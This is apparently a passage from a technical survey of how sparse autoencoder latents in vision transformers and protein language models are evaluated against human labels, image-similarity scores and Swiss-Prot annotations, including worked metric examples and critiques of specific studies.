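A vision transformer has one token for each patch of the image. CLIP ViT-L/14, the model in most of the studies below, divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 16 × 16 = 256 patches. It also has a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole picture. A latent trained on patches can show where in the picture it is active. A latent trained on class tokens is on or off for the whole picture, which suits labels such as "there is a giraffe in this photo" but doesn't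 show which part of the photo the latent responds to.

Because no list of labels for photographs is complete, a perfect latent for tennis courts may look like a faulty latent for tennis rackets.

The vision model's training also affects what a match between a latent and a human label shows. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, by giving each picture a vector similar to that of its caption. If captions often mention umbrellas, this training pushes CLIP to separate pictures with umbrellas from pictures without them. The people who label test images use the same word, so a latent for umbrellas may exist because the captions had already organised the model around things that have names. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so a match in DINOv2 is better evidence that a concept can emerge from the images themselves. Supervised vision transformers, which learn to predict labels such as "koala",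 have the same problem as CLIP when researchers test them on those labels.

### Bird attributes and everyday objects

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison with human labels. It uses photographs of birds from CUB, labeled for 312 attributes such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, labeled for 80 kinds of object.

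The researchers trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on the class tokens from the last layer of CLIP and DINOv2. In all designs except JumpReLU, about 32 latents were active per image, which is the average number of attributes in a CUB photo.

They counted a latent as on whenever its activation was above zero. One version of their score takes the latent with the best F1 for each attribute, like coverage in chess. Another allows a group of up to three latents, which a program chooses as follows:

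1. Choose the latent that best matches the attribute.
2. Set aside the images that this latent covers, and choose the latent that best matches the remaining images with the attribute.
3. Stop after three latents, or earlier if another latent would not improve the group's F1.

The group counts as on if any of its latents is on. This resembles board reconstruction, but with a limit on the number of latents and no minimum precision. To choose each latent, the researchers tried several versions of the F score:

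F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary F1. With β = 0.5, precision counts for more, and this setting usually gave the best groups. To see why, suppose 100 images have a striped breast. Latent A is on in 50 of them and nowhere else. Latent B is on in 95 of them but also in 65 other images. B has the higher F1 (0.73 against 0.67), but A has the higher F_0.5 (0.83 against 0.64). If the program starts with A, it can add a latent C that is on in 45 of the remaining 50 images and in five without a striped breast, and the group's F1 rises to 0.95. If it starts with B, it can never remove the 65 false detections, so the group's F1 can't exceed about 0.75.

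Larger dictionaries are more likely to match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. That score rose steadily as the dictionary grew. They didn't test a vision model with random weights, so some matches, such as those for brown feathers, might come directly from the pixels.

Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents in all four designs and for both vision models. The paper reports most scores only in graphs, but it gives some figures for Matryoshka dictionaries trained on CLIP and COCO. With groups of up to ten latents, the average F1 was 0.34 above the untrained baseline for 256 latents and 0.40 above it for 2,048. Combining the ten latents with the best individual scores gave gains of only 0.08 and 0.16, because this method didn't check whether each latent helped and so added false detections.

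The researchers allowed groups of up to 20 latents from a TopK dictionary for each CUB attribute, and half of the attributes used five or fewer. This looks like the feature splitting found in chess.

On CUB, all the dictionaries scored well below linear probes. Wrong labels alone can't explain this gap, because the probes used the same labels. Much of the information about birds was therefore linearly readable, but the dictionaries didn't isolate it.

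The best dictionary size depended on the autoencoder's design. For CLIP on CUB, Matryoshka did best with 256 latents, BatchTopK with 512 and TopK with 2,048, while JumpReLU was still improving at 4,096. The CUB training set has only about 6,000 photos, each supplying one class token, so the largest dictionaries had more than two latents for every three training examples. As BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries grew, they reconstructed class tokens from new CUB images less accurately, which suggests overfitting. Their worse results at larger sizes on CUB are therefore weak evidence that large dictionaries are worse in general.

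Dictionaries trained on DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, still matched human labels. On CUB, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries scored slightly higher with DINOv2 than with CLIP, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka scored lower. On COCO the two models gave similar results. Single latents did poorly on CUB with DINOv2 at every dictionary size, so captions may help a model represent an attribute in a way that one latent can capture. But the researchers used the large version of CLIP and the small version of DINOv2, so model size could also explain the difference.

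### Changing one thing in a photograph

A latent that matches "umbrella" may respond to rain or wet streets instead. To find out, Klotz and colleagues edited photographs with an image generator, Flux2, much as chess researchers take a piece off the board. In CUB photographs they changed one attribute of the bird, such as making a solid breast spotted, and in COCO photographs they removed one kind of object.

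They then checked whether the latents they had matched to the attribute responded to the edit:

score = (change for the added attribute) − (change for the removed attribute)

Each change is the share of pictures in which the attribute's group is on after the edit, minus the share before it. If the group for "spotted" goes from being on in 10% of pictures to 60%, and the group for "solid" goes from 70% to 30%, the score is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. The highest possible score is 2 on CUB and 1 on COCO, where the researchers only removed objects.

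Untrained dictionaries scored close to zero, so chance alone does not explain the matches in trained dictionaries. But dictionaries that matched the labels better did not always respond better to the edits. In TopK dictionaries for CLIP and CUB, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, the response of most designs got worse in the largest dictionaries even though the match did not. These declines were milder with DINOv2.

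The edits also affected latents that should have stayed the same. On average, 12% of the groups for untouched objects switched on or off in COCO, and 21% of the groups for untouched attributes in CUB. Klotz and colleagues consider this low. But if all 312 attributes count, changing one feature of a bird switched about 65 other groups. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a bird with a newly striped breast may also look more striped on its belly. Others may come from faulty edits. People rechecked a sample of the CUB pairs that had passed an automatic filter and rejected 10.7%. For COCO, people checked about 4,000 of the 9,000 generated pairs and kept 2,534.

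Generated scenes give researchers more control. Klotz and colleagues describe a benchmark by Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), who built images as collages of separate objects and tested whether each kind of object had a latent that was active when it was present. Researchers know everything in a collage and can combine objects that seldom appear together in photographs. But collages are less visually varied than photographs, so they may contain little for a large dictionary to represent.

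| Test images | What researchers know | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with human labels | What people chose to record | Realistic variety | Missing or wrong labels, and concepts that usually occur together |
| Edited photographs | Which attribute or object should have changed | Separates a concept from its usual surroundings | Faulty edits, and only for concepts that a generator can edit |
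| Collages of objects | Every object in the scene | Exact labels and free choice of combinations | Unrealistic scenes, and no test of concepts outside the collage |

A dictionary that does well on collages could still fail on photographs, where objects are partly hidden and backgrounds are complicated. A failure on collages would be more informative about the autoencoder if probes could still find the objects.

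### Scoring latents by how similar their images are

Most published evidence for vision dictionaries uses no list of concepts. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity score, which measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble each other. A separate vision model, in their case DINOv2, turns each image into a vector. The score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

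score = Σ (a_n × a_m × s_nm) / Σ (a_n × a_m)

Here a_n is the latent's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and s_nm is the similarity between images n and m. Suppose a latent has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two koalas and 0.1 on a car. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the car. The weights for the three pairs are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is 0.738/0.98 = 0.75. The unweighted average would be 0.37.

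The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that divisor, a latent active on 1% of images could score at most about 0.0001. Since the paper reports scores of up to 1, the researchers presumably divided by the total weight.

One study trained dictionaries on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In each of the five places it tested, the best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.73 in a BatchTopK dictionary of the same width, and between 0.82 and 0.86 in a Matryoshka dictionary. In dictionaries 64 times as wide, the best latents scored 1.00.

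The best latent's score is a poor guide to the rest of a dictionary, and a latent that is active on only a few nearly identical photos can easily get a perfect score. About 90% of the latents in a Matryoshka dictionary of the same width scored higher than the original neurons, which is more informative. Scores across all latents rose as dictionaries widened to four times the width of the activation, then fell. At 64 times, they were partly below those of the narrowest dictionary.

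Even this comparison is biased towards the latents, because a raw neuron has some activation on nearly every image, so its score averages over nearly all pairs. Keeping only each neuron's strongest activations would make the comparison fairer.

In a survey with 1,000 questions, 71 participants chose which of two sets of 16 images seemed more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. But participants saw only the images with the strongest activations, so their answers don't show whether a latent means the same thing when it is weakly active, or how many examples of the concept it misses.

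The score is also biased against some good latents. A latent for the colour red would be active on pictures of apples, buses and sunsets. These pictures aren't very similar, so the latent would score poorly even if it detected red perfectly.

Pach and colleagues also tested whether latents affect a model's behaviour. They put a dictionary between CLIP and LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, and asked for a love poem about a blank white picture. As they raised the value of a latent for pencils, the poem gradually turned into one about pencils. They then set 1,000 latents to a high value, one at a time, and asked LLaVA to name the image's content in one word. The average similarity between that word and the images that most strongly activate the latent rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, correct pairs of class names and images averaged 0.283, and random pairs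 averaged 0.185.

Other positive evidence is also mostly about usefulness. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* reports that latents help to detect images unlike those in the training data and reflect how a vision model's concepts are organised. It also reports that latents can steer image generators, but the steering worked through the part that processes text, so it is not evidence about visual concepts. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders on patches and treated each latent as a testable hypothesis about the vision model. None of this measures what share of a list of concepts the dictionaries recover.

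### The score depends on the model that judges similarity

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) criticises the MonoSemanticity score because some vision models give all images similar vectors. On Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, the average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model that connects images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3. When the paper used each model in turn to score the same latents, the scores were always highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

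The reason is simple. If a latent is active on random images, its score should be close to the average similarity between all images. A meaningless latent would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP as the judge and 0.07 with DINOv3. One possible correction is to subtract this baseline, m:

corrected score = (score − m) / (1 − m)

A score of 0.60 then becomes 0.17 with CLIP as the judge but 0.57 with DINOv3.

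Pach and colleagues used the same judge for neurons and latents, so this criticism doesn't undermine their main comparison. But it means scores from papers with different judges aren't comparable.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no second model. For two images that activate a latent, they count the latents active on both and divide by the number active on either. If latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active on one image and 3, 4 and 5 on the other, the result is 2/5 = 0.4. The score is the average over many such pairs.

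The researchers tested 18 dictionaries for each vision model. They removed the latents that a classifier relied on most for a given class and measured how much accuracy the classifier lost. With CLIP, the new score predicted this loss better than the old MonoSemanticity score. When they removed four latents, the new score's correlation with the loss was 0.86, and the old score's was 0.65. With DINOv3, the old score did slightly better, as expected if CLIP's similar vectors caused the problem. But the DINOv3 model tested was a convolutional network, not a transformer.

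The new score also has a weakness. It is calculated from the dictionary's own latents, and it is higher for latents that are always active in the same surroundings. A latent that failed to distinguish sand from sea could score well because beaches usually contain both. A perfect latent for red would again score poorly.

Labels can give a different ranking from similarity. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, measured both for TopK dictionaries with 8,192 latents. Their label-based score, class purity, finds the ImageNet class on which a latent is active most often, then calculates what share of all the images that activate the latent belong to that class. A weighted version counts strong activations more. With 32 active latents, the results were:

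| Vision model | MonoSemanticity | Purity | Weighted purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| SigLIP2, also trained with captions | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The supervised model has the lowest MonoSemanticity score but the highest weighted purity, perhaps because it was trained on class labels. Purity also gives low scores to latents that represent wheels or fur, even though such latents should be active on many classes. The two scores sometimes move in the same direction, though. When Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on activations that TopK was about to discard, the supervised model's MonoSemanticity score rose from 0.35 to 0.47 and its purity from 0.24 to 0.38.

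A more serious problem with the MonoSemanticity score is that it may not show whether the autoencoder has learned anything. When Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole dictionaries, it hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations, whereas their own label-based scores did distinguish them.

### Scoring descriptions of image latents

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapts the explanation scores for language models to images. The method divides each image into 16 squares and has a model describe each square in words. A language model reads the descriptions and activations for five images that strongly activate a latent, and names the concept. It then uses this concept to predict the latent's activations on ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

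Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of dictionary design, vision model and dataset. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions of the squares in one of these set-ups, the score fell to about zero, so the score depends on the content of the images. In a small survey of 16 people and two latents, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 over 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

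The explanation score was not strongly correlated with the MonoSemanticity score or with the usual measures of reconstruction, sparsity and dictionary structure. The dictionary with the highest explanation score, 0.43, had a MonoSemanticity score of only 0.001.

There are two reasons for caution. About half of the latents in the ReLU dictionaries and a fifth of those in the TopK dictionaries were active at a time, so the dictionaries were hardly sparse. The MonoSemanticity scores are also suspiciously low, between 0.0004 and 0.106. For every vision model and dataset, the design with the fewest active latents scored lowest, although Pach and colleagues found that stricter sparsity raises the score. One would expect this pattern if Chiaburu and colleagues had followed the printed formula, which gives latents lower scores for being rarely active.

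The explanation scores provide no evidence that training on captions makes latents easier to describe. Averaged over designs and datasets, the score was 0.23 for SigLIP, which learned from captions, compared with 0.26 for DINOv2 and 0.19 for a supervised model.

### The most active patch may not contain the cause

Attention moves information between patches, so by the later layers a patch of floor can carry information about something elsewhere in the picture. This can mislead people who interpret a patch latent by looking at the patches where it is most active, as is often done.

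In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP latent that was most active on a patch of background floor. Someone who looked only at that patch might call it a latent for floors. They traced the activation back through the network and found that it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They call the latent "despair" and report that it is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

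To find such causes, they started with the latent's activation and worked backwards through the layers, dividing responsibility for it among each layer's inputs until they reached the image patches. Because this division is approximate, they tested it by starting with a blank image and adding the original patches one at a time, beginning with those that seemed most important. Patches chosen by tracing restored the latent's activation faster than patches where the latent was most active. Tracing helped a little even for latents whose location seemed to match their meaning.

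Han and colleagues then checked the first 100 latents in each layer by eye, looking for latents whose most active patches differed from the patches that caused the activation. These mismatches were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, where they affected about 14 of the 100 latents. With a sample this small, the true share in layer 22 could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. The affected latents often represent abstract or combined concepts, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

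This affects tests with labels too. If researchers scored patch latents against outlines of objects, a latent that detected dogs perfectly but was active on the grass beside them would count as wrong. Scoring whole images avoids this error, but it can't distinguish a latent for dogs from one for the grass that dogs often stand on. Researchers can use the edited photographs to make that distinction.

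### Which concepts the dictionaries match

Objects match better than the details of birds. Klotz and colleagues got clearly higher scores on COCO than on CUB, and suggest that this is because COCO's 80 categories are fewer and more distinct. They also show the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents for some concepts:

| Concept | What the strongest images showed |
|---|---|
| Giraffe | Giraffes in all four images, with both matching rules and both dictionary sizes shown |
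| Horse | Mostly horses, but some dictionaries also picked a dog or a bench |
| Sports ball | Tennis scenes, one of them without a visible ball |
| Cone-shaped bill | Correct in all four |
| Brown upper parts | Correct in all four |
| Orange upper parts | Orange birds, but in three of the four the orange was on the underside |
| Striped breast | Stripes in all four, though one photo had the wrong label |
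| Purple underparts | Wrong in all four; very few birds in the collection have them |

The dictionary seems to represent "orange" but not where on the bird the orange is. Rare attributes are also difficult, at least with so few training photos. But four images per concept don't show how many cases the latents miss.

For parts and textures, most of the evidence comes from people's descriptions of latents, not from scores against labels. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers about 6,600 latents from all layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the supervised model's latents easier to interpret than its neurons in every layer. Latents in early layers mostly responded to colours, lines and simple textures, and those in later layers to parts and whole objects. One latent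 in the supervised model, for example, responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animals.

Latents in the middle layers were harder to interpret. Some responded to vanishing points or to the narrow space between two objects, concepts that a list of human labels would seldom include.

A few visual features do have exact values. The same study found early latents that each responded to curves at a particular angle and together covered all angles. Other latents responded to particular rows, columns or patches, and together covered the whole image. The position latents are less impressive than the curve latents, because a vision transformer receives each patch's position as part of its input. Dividing the image into patches can also distort a simple concept such as a corner. One early latent was active when an L-shaped corner fitted inside one patch, but not when the corner was split across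 several. A person who labelled every corner in the image would count the split corners as misses, although the latent may accurately describe what that layer can detect.

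## Protein models and other biological data: incomplete expert labels

Unlike recognising a giraffe in a photo, recognising the part of a protein that binds zinc takes a specialist and often an experiment. The reference lists for protein models therefore come from databases. Because these databases contain only what biologists have studied and recorded, a latent that matches nothing on such a list is harder to interpret than an unmatched latent in a chess model.

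### Amino acids as tokens

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, built from 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. ESM-2 and similar models treat each amino acid in the chain, called a residue, as a token and learn by predicting hidden residues from the ones on both sides.

The sequences don't include shapes or functions, but they contain evidence of both. For example, a zinc finger is a small structure that typically holds a zinc ion with four residues, mostly cysteines and histidines. Changing any of the four tends to ruin the structure, so evolution preserves them. A model that recognises a zinc finger can therefore predict a hidden cysteine. Residues that touch in the folded protein also tend to change together over evolution. Simon and Zou cite 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues, who concluded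 that protein language models mainly store such evolutionary patterns instead of learning the physics of folding. A latent for zinc fingers may therefore represent a familiar sequence pattern without representing anything about zinc.

Most of these studies use Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt database. Its labels mark sites, such as a single residue that takes part in a chemical reaction; motifs, which are short functional patterns; and domains, which are longer units of structure or function, often over a hundred residues long.

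### Counting recall by domain

To compare latents with Swiss-Prot, Simon and Zou turned the database entries for 50,000 proteins into yes-or-no labels for each residue. They kept the 433 concepts that occurred in more than ten domains or 1,500 residues. They scaled each latent's activations to lie between 0 and 1 and tried five thresholds for counting the latent as on.

For a site, the F1 score works as it does in chess. For a domain it can be very misleading, because many latents respond to only a few characteristic residues. One latent is on at two residues in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which belongs to enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. On the 45 such proteins in the test set, it had perfect precision. But the domain is so long that these two residues give a recall of only 0.011, and an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count precision by residue but recall by domain:

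precision = correct residues / all residues where the latent is on

recall = domains with at least one correct residue / all domains

The same latent now has recall and F1 of 1.0. This is a fair score for detecting that the domain is present, but the latent doesn't show where the domain begins or ends.

The way recall is counted can change the results substantially. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for a structure prediction model with the neurons of a 650-million-parameter ESM-2. When they counted recall by residue, 0.8% of concepts had a neuron with an F1 of at least 0.5. When one correct residue was enough for a whole protein complex, the share rose to 19.7%. For their better dictionary, it rose from 29.1% to 53.2%.

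Counting by domain doesn't make chance matches likely, at least for rare domains. A latent active at random residues could hit nearly every long domain at least once, but its precision would only equal the share of residues in the domain. If that share were 1%, its F1 would be at most 0.02.

A bigger concern is that Simon and Zou split the proteins at random into one set for choosing matches and another for scoring them. Many proteins share an ancestor and have similar sequences, so both sets probably contain close relatives. This is like putting neighbouring positions from one chess game into both sets. Keeping each protein family in a single set would make the test stricter.

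### What the small model's dictionaries match

Simon and Zou used the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. Its latents matched as many as 143 concepts, about a third of the list and far more than its neurons or the shuffled model did. This count is from the 2024 preprint and may have changed, because Simon and Zou refer to "hundreds of known biological concepts" in a revised abstract.

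The best layer has 2,548 matching latents for at most 143 concepts, or about 18 or more latents per concept on average. Some of them detect different parts of the same thing. For example, three latents respond to the binding site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. One is active just before the loop where the reaction takes place, and the other two at different places near the loop.

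In other cases the closest label on the list is too narrow for the latent. Three latents matched the label for the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped structure in the outer membrane of bacteria, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first is specific to these receptors, while the other two respond to beta barrels more broadly. Both still count as matches because their scores exceed 0.5.

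Simon and Zou also changed some latents while the model ran. Collagen, the main protein in skin and tendons, has a glycine at every third position, and three latents respond to this pattern. Simon and Zou raised these latents at one glycine and hid the residue three positions later. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position, although they had changed nothing there. In a longer sequence, the effect continued at every third position and faded around the fifth hidden one. Latents for glycine in general affected only the position where they were raised. The test needs no database, and although Simon and Zou tried only a few short sequences, it is good evidence that the model uses the three latents for the repeating pattern.

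### A model with 3 billion parameters

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same test to the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, which the structure prediction program ESMFold uses. They compared it with the 8-million-parameter model on a list of 476 concepts. The table shows how many concepts of each main type had a latent with an F1 above 0.5. Each cell gives the number for a Matryoshka dictionary, then the number for a TopK dictionary.

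| Type of concept | On the list | 3 billion parameters | 8 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 193 / 195 | 50 / 72 |
| Regions of interest | 55 | 19 / 20 | 10 / 13 |
| Short motifs | 37 | 6 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Targeting peptides, which direct a protein to its place in the cell | 5 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| All concepts | 476 | 233 / 233 | 72 / 95 |

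Domains account for nearly nine in ten of the additional matches. Short motifs remained difficult, with at most six of 37 matched even in the larger model. The autoencoder's design did not affect the total for the larger model and had only a modest effect for the smaller one.

The larger model may do better because it encodes more information about proteins, because its dictionaries isolate that information better, or both. Linear probes for the 476 concepts would help distinguish these explanations, but Parsan and colleagues didn't train any.

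Some evidence suggests that the larger model has learned more. Even without a dictionary, it predicted which distant residues touch in the folded protein more accurately than the smaller model for nearly every protein. Replacing its activations with reconstructions changed its accuracy little in a sample of 50 proteins.

But the dictionaries probably account for part of the gap too. Both models' dictionaries had 20,480 latents with 100 active per residue, although the activations have 2,560 numbers in the larger model and only 320 in the smaller. Using 100 active latents to describe 320 numbers is hardly sparse. On the same small model, Simon and Zou matched 143 of 433 concepts, or 33%, whereas Parsan and colleagues matched 15% and 20%. Simon and Zou had an advantage because they trained 20 dictionaries per layer and kept the one with the best match for the most concepts. Their count may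 also combine several layers. Still, the small model evidently contains more concepts than the 95 that Parsan and colleagues matched.

Parsan and colleagues also checked whether their dictionaries preserve the information ESMFold uses to predict structure. For 17 test proteins, they gave ESMFold only the last layer's activations. Its predictions differed from the experimental structures by an average of 2.9 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) with the original activations, 3.2 with the reconstructions and 15.1 with no activations. This is strong evidence that the dictionaries reconstruct the activations accurately, but not that they recover the model's features.

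### When a latent matches nothing

Simon and Zou found no matching concept for three quarters of the latents even in their best layer, and they reported that less than 20% of latents were labelled across layers. Some of the unmatched latents may be meaningless, while others may represent something missing from the reference list.

The simplest gap is a missing entry for a known concept. One latent responds to a conserved residue in the Nudix box, a motif that binds metal ions. Among the proteins that activated it strongly, only one had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif recorded for this protein in InterPro, another protein database. They found a similar case for peptidase S1, an enzyme domain. In both cases, the latent probably detected a real feature that Swiss-Prot had not labeled.

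The gap is larger when the list omits a concept entirely. Simon and Zou found a cluster of three latents with similar directions, none of which matched any of the 433 concepts. All three were most active at specific sites in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. One activated on a narrower set of these enzymes, and the other two activated on nearby but different residues.

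Swiss-Prot already names many of these proteins as glycosyltransferases, so this isn't a discovery of an unknown kind of protein. Simon and Zou left the fields containing those names out of their 433 concepts. They also left out protein families, membrane-spanning regions, DNA-binding regions and repeats, all of which Swiss-Prot records. A latent that matched membrane-spanning regions perfectly would therefore have counted as unlabelled.

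Protein families may be the most important omission. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes ESM-2's latents as a mixture of general and family-specific ones. In a separate experiment, Gujral and colleagues found that latents most often represented protein families and certain functions, such as metabolic processes (MIT CSAIL, *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*). Adding these fields to the list would show how many of the unlabelled latents represent something biologists already know.

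Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, describe 1,200 randomly chosen latents and use the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. The accuracy of these predictions was only weakly correlated with how well a latent matched Swiss-Prot labels (r = 0.11), so many latents without a label seem to respond to something consistent.

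Claude's success depends on what Swiss-Prot already contains, because Claude received the proteins' names, families and functions. It also predicted only the strongest activation in each protein, not which residues caused it. The description of one latent in the glycosyltransferase cluster reached a correlation of 0.80, which is good evidence that the latent responds to these enzymes but weak evidence about exactly where in them it activates.

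### Confirming a proposed site

The exact site matters because Simon and Zou used a latent from this work to propose new database entries. In one glycosyltransferase, Swiss-Prot marks the residues that bind a magnesium ion and UDP-GlcNAc, the molecule that carries the sugar, and the latent is active on the residues next to them. They suggest that the enzymes without such labels bind the same molecules at the corresponding places, but say this needs further validation.

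Several checks could support or refute the proposal:

- Another database: This is the cheapest check, and it worked for the Nudix protein. However, InterPro confirmed only that the motif was somewhere in that protein, not that it was where the latent was active.
- Sequence alignment: A program can line up an unlabelled enzyme with the labelled one and copy the binding sites across. If it proposes the same residues, they may well be correct, but the latent has added nothing new.
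- A structure with the sugar carrier bound: If researchers have determined one experimentally, they can measure whether the proposed residues touch the molecule.
- Mutation: Biologists can replace the proposed residues and measure whether the enzyme still attaches sugars. Replacing other well-conserved residues would provide a comparison, since many mutations harm an enzyme without affecting its binding site.

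*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* shows how existing laboratory data can help with the last of these. It uses data from deep mutational scanning, in which biologists measure how well many slightly altered versions of one protein work. The more residues at which a mutation weakened a latent that matched a functional label, the more function the protein lost. The laboratory data was not used to train the dictionary or label its latents, so the result is independent evidence that such latents track something a protein needs to function. The same test on unlabelled latents could show which ones are worth studying.

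### ProtSAE: labels during training

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, avoid the search for matches by assigning concepts to latents in advance. They extend the loss of a TopK autoencoder with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + label loss + ontology loss

The label loss is low when the latent assigned to a concept, such as iron binding, detects the proteins with that label. The ontology loss enforces logical relations between concepts. For example, every protein that binds iron also binds a metal. The remaining latents learn without labels, as usual.

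Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict proteins' functions from autoencoder latents on the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2. They scored each classifier at its best threshold, using a version of F1 averaged over proteins. ProtSAE scored 0.579, a linear probe on the raw activations 0.537, and an ordinary TopK autoencoder 0.444. ProtSAE may therefore be useful, but it was trained with labels that specified which concepts to represent, which makes it closer to a set of linear probes built into a dictionary. Its score isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders recover concepts without labels.

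The comparison is more informative about the ordinary autoencoder, whose classifier did worse than the probe even though it could combine all the latents. Some information about function that the probe could use was therefore missing from the latents or harder to extract from them.

Liu and colleagues also tried letting the reconstruction loss adjust the directions of the assigned latents. Reconstruction improved slightly, but the latents became much worse at detecting their concepts. At least in this model, the directions that help most with reconstruction differ from those that best detect the listed functions. One reason may be that these labels describe a whole protein, while each activation belongs to a single residue.

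### The ESMC dictionary: a description for every latent

ESMC is a newer family of protein language models. Biohub, a research organisation, has released sparse autoencoders for it, with human-readable descriptions. The main autoencoder is for the 6-billion-parameter model and has 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active per residue.

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that GPT-5 described all 16,384 latents in a dictionary built by others and sorted them into 14 categories. The categories include structural motifs (3,096 latents), binding sites (2,984) and catalysis (1,189). The paper names eleven of the categories, which together contain all but 271 of the latents.

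The share of latents with a description (nearly all) and the share with one of Simon and Zou's labels (less than 20%) measure different things. A Swiss-Prot label requires a good match on new proteins, whereas a language model can write a plausible description of almost any latent. Hu and colleagues warn that the descriptions may contain errors or oversimplifications.

Hu and colleagues tested the latents by predicting enzyme classes. Given only which 64 latents were strongest for each protein, a linear classifier chose the right one of 161 classes for 78.9% of enzymes. Adding the strengths of those latents raised this to 85.6%. BLASTp, a standard program that searches for similar known proteins, got 80.5%, and a classifier based on triplets of amino acids got 57.3%. The latents clearly contain information about enzymes, but the researchers didn't test a classifier on ESMC's raw activations,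 so it is unclear whether the dictionary improves prediction or only preserves information already in the activations.

They also looked for the latents most informative about each of seven broad enzyme classes. For hydrolases, which split molecules using water, the most informative latent's description mentions a suitable catalytic site. By a rough calculation from their figures, however, knowing whether this latent is active removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The latent could still detect one kind of hydrolase precisely, and testing its precision and recall would show whether it does.

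Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of little-studied proteins that may be enzymes. They selected these groups with keywords from a database, not with latents, so the list is not evidence about the dictionary. Their counts by class add up to only 24,567.

### Structure prediction and pairs of residues

Migliorini and colleagues studied Boltz-2, which predicts the joint structure of proteins and small molecules and how strongly they bind. Boltz-2 stores a vector for each token and another for each pair of tokens. A protein with 300 residues has 90,000 pairs, so giving each pair its own latents would produce too many activations to interpret.

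PairSAE instead summarises each token's role in the table of pairs, adds this summary to the token's own vector, and encodes the two together. From the resulting latents h, the decoder rebuilds both the token's vector and the vector for each pair:

ẑ_ij = D_row h_i + D_col h_j + b

Here D_row and D_col contain the latents' directions for the first and second token of a pair. Since the formula only adds a part for each token, it can't represent everything about a pair. Suppose a protein has four cysteines, with bonds between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4. The formula implies that

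ẑ_12 + ẑ_34 = ẑ_14 + ẑ_32

A linear readout therefore can't give both bonded pairs a higher value than both unbonded ones. The latents can show that all four cysteines are bonded, but the reconstructed pairs can't fully show which cysteines are bonded to each other.

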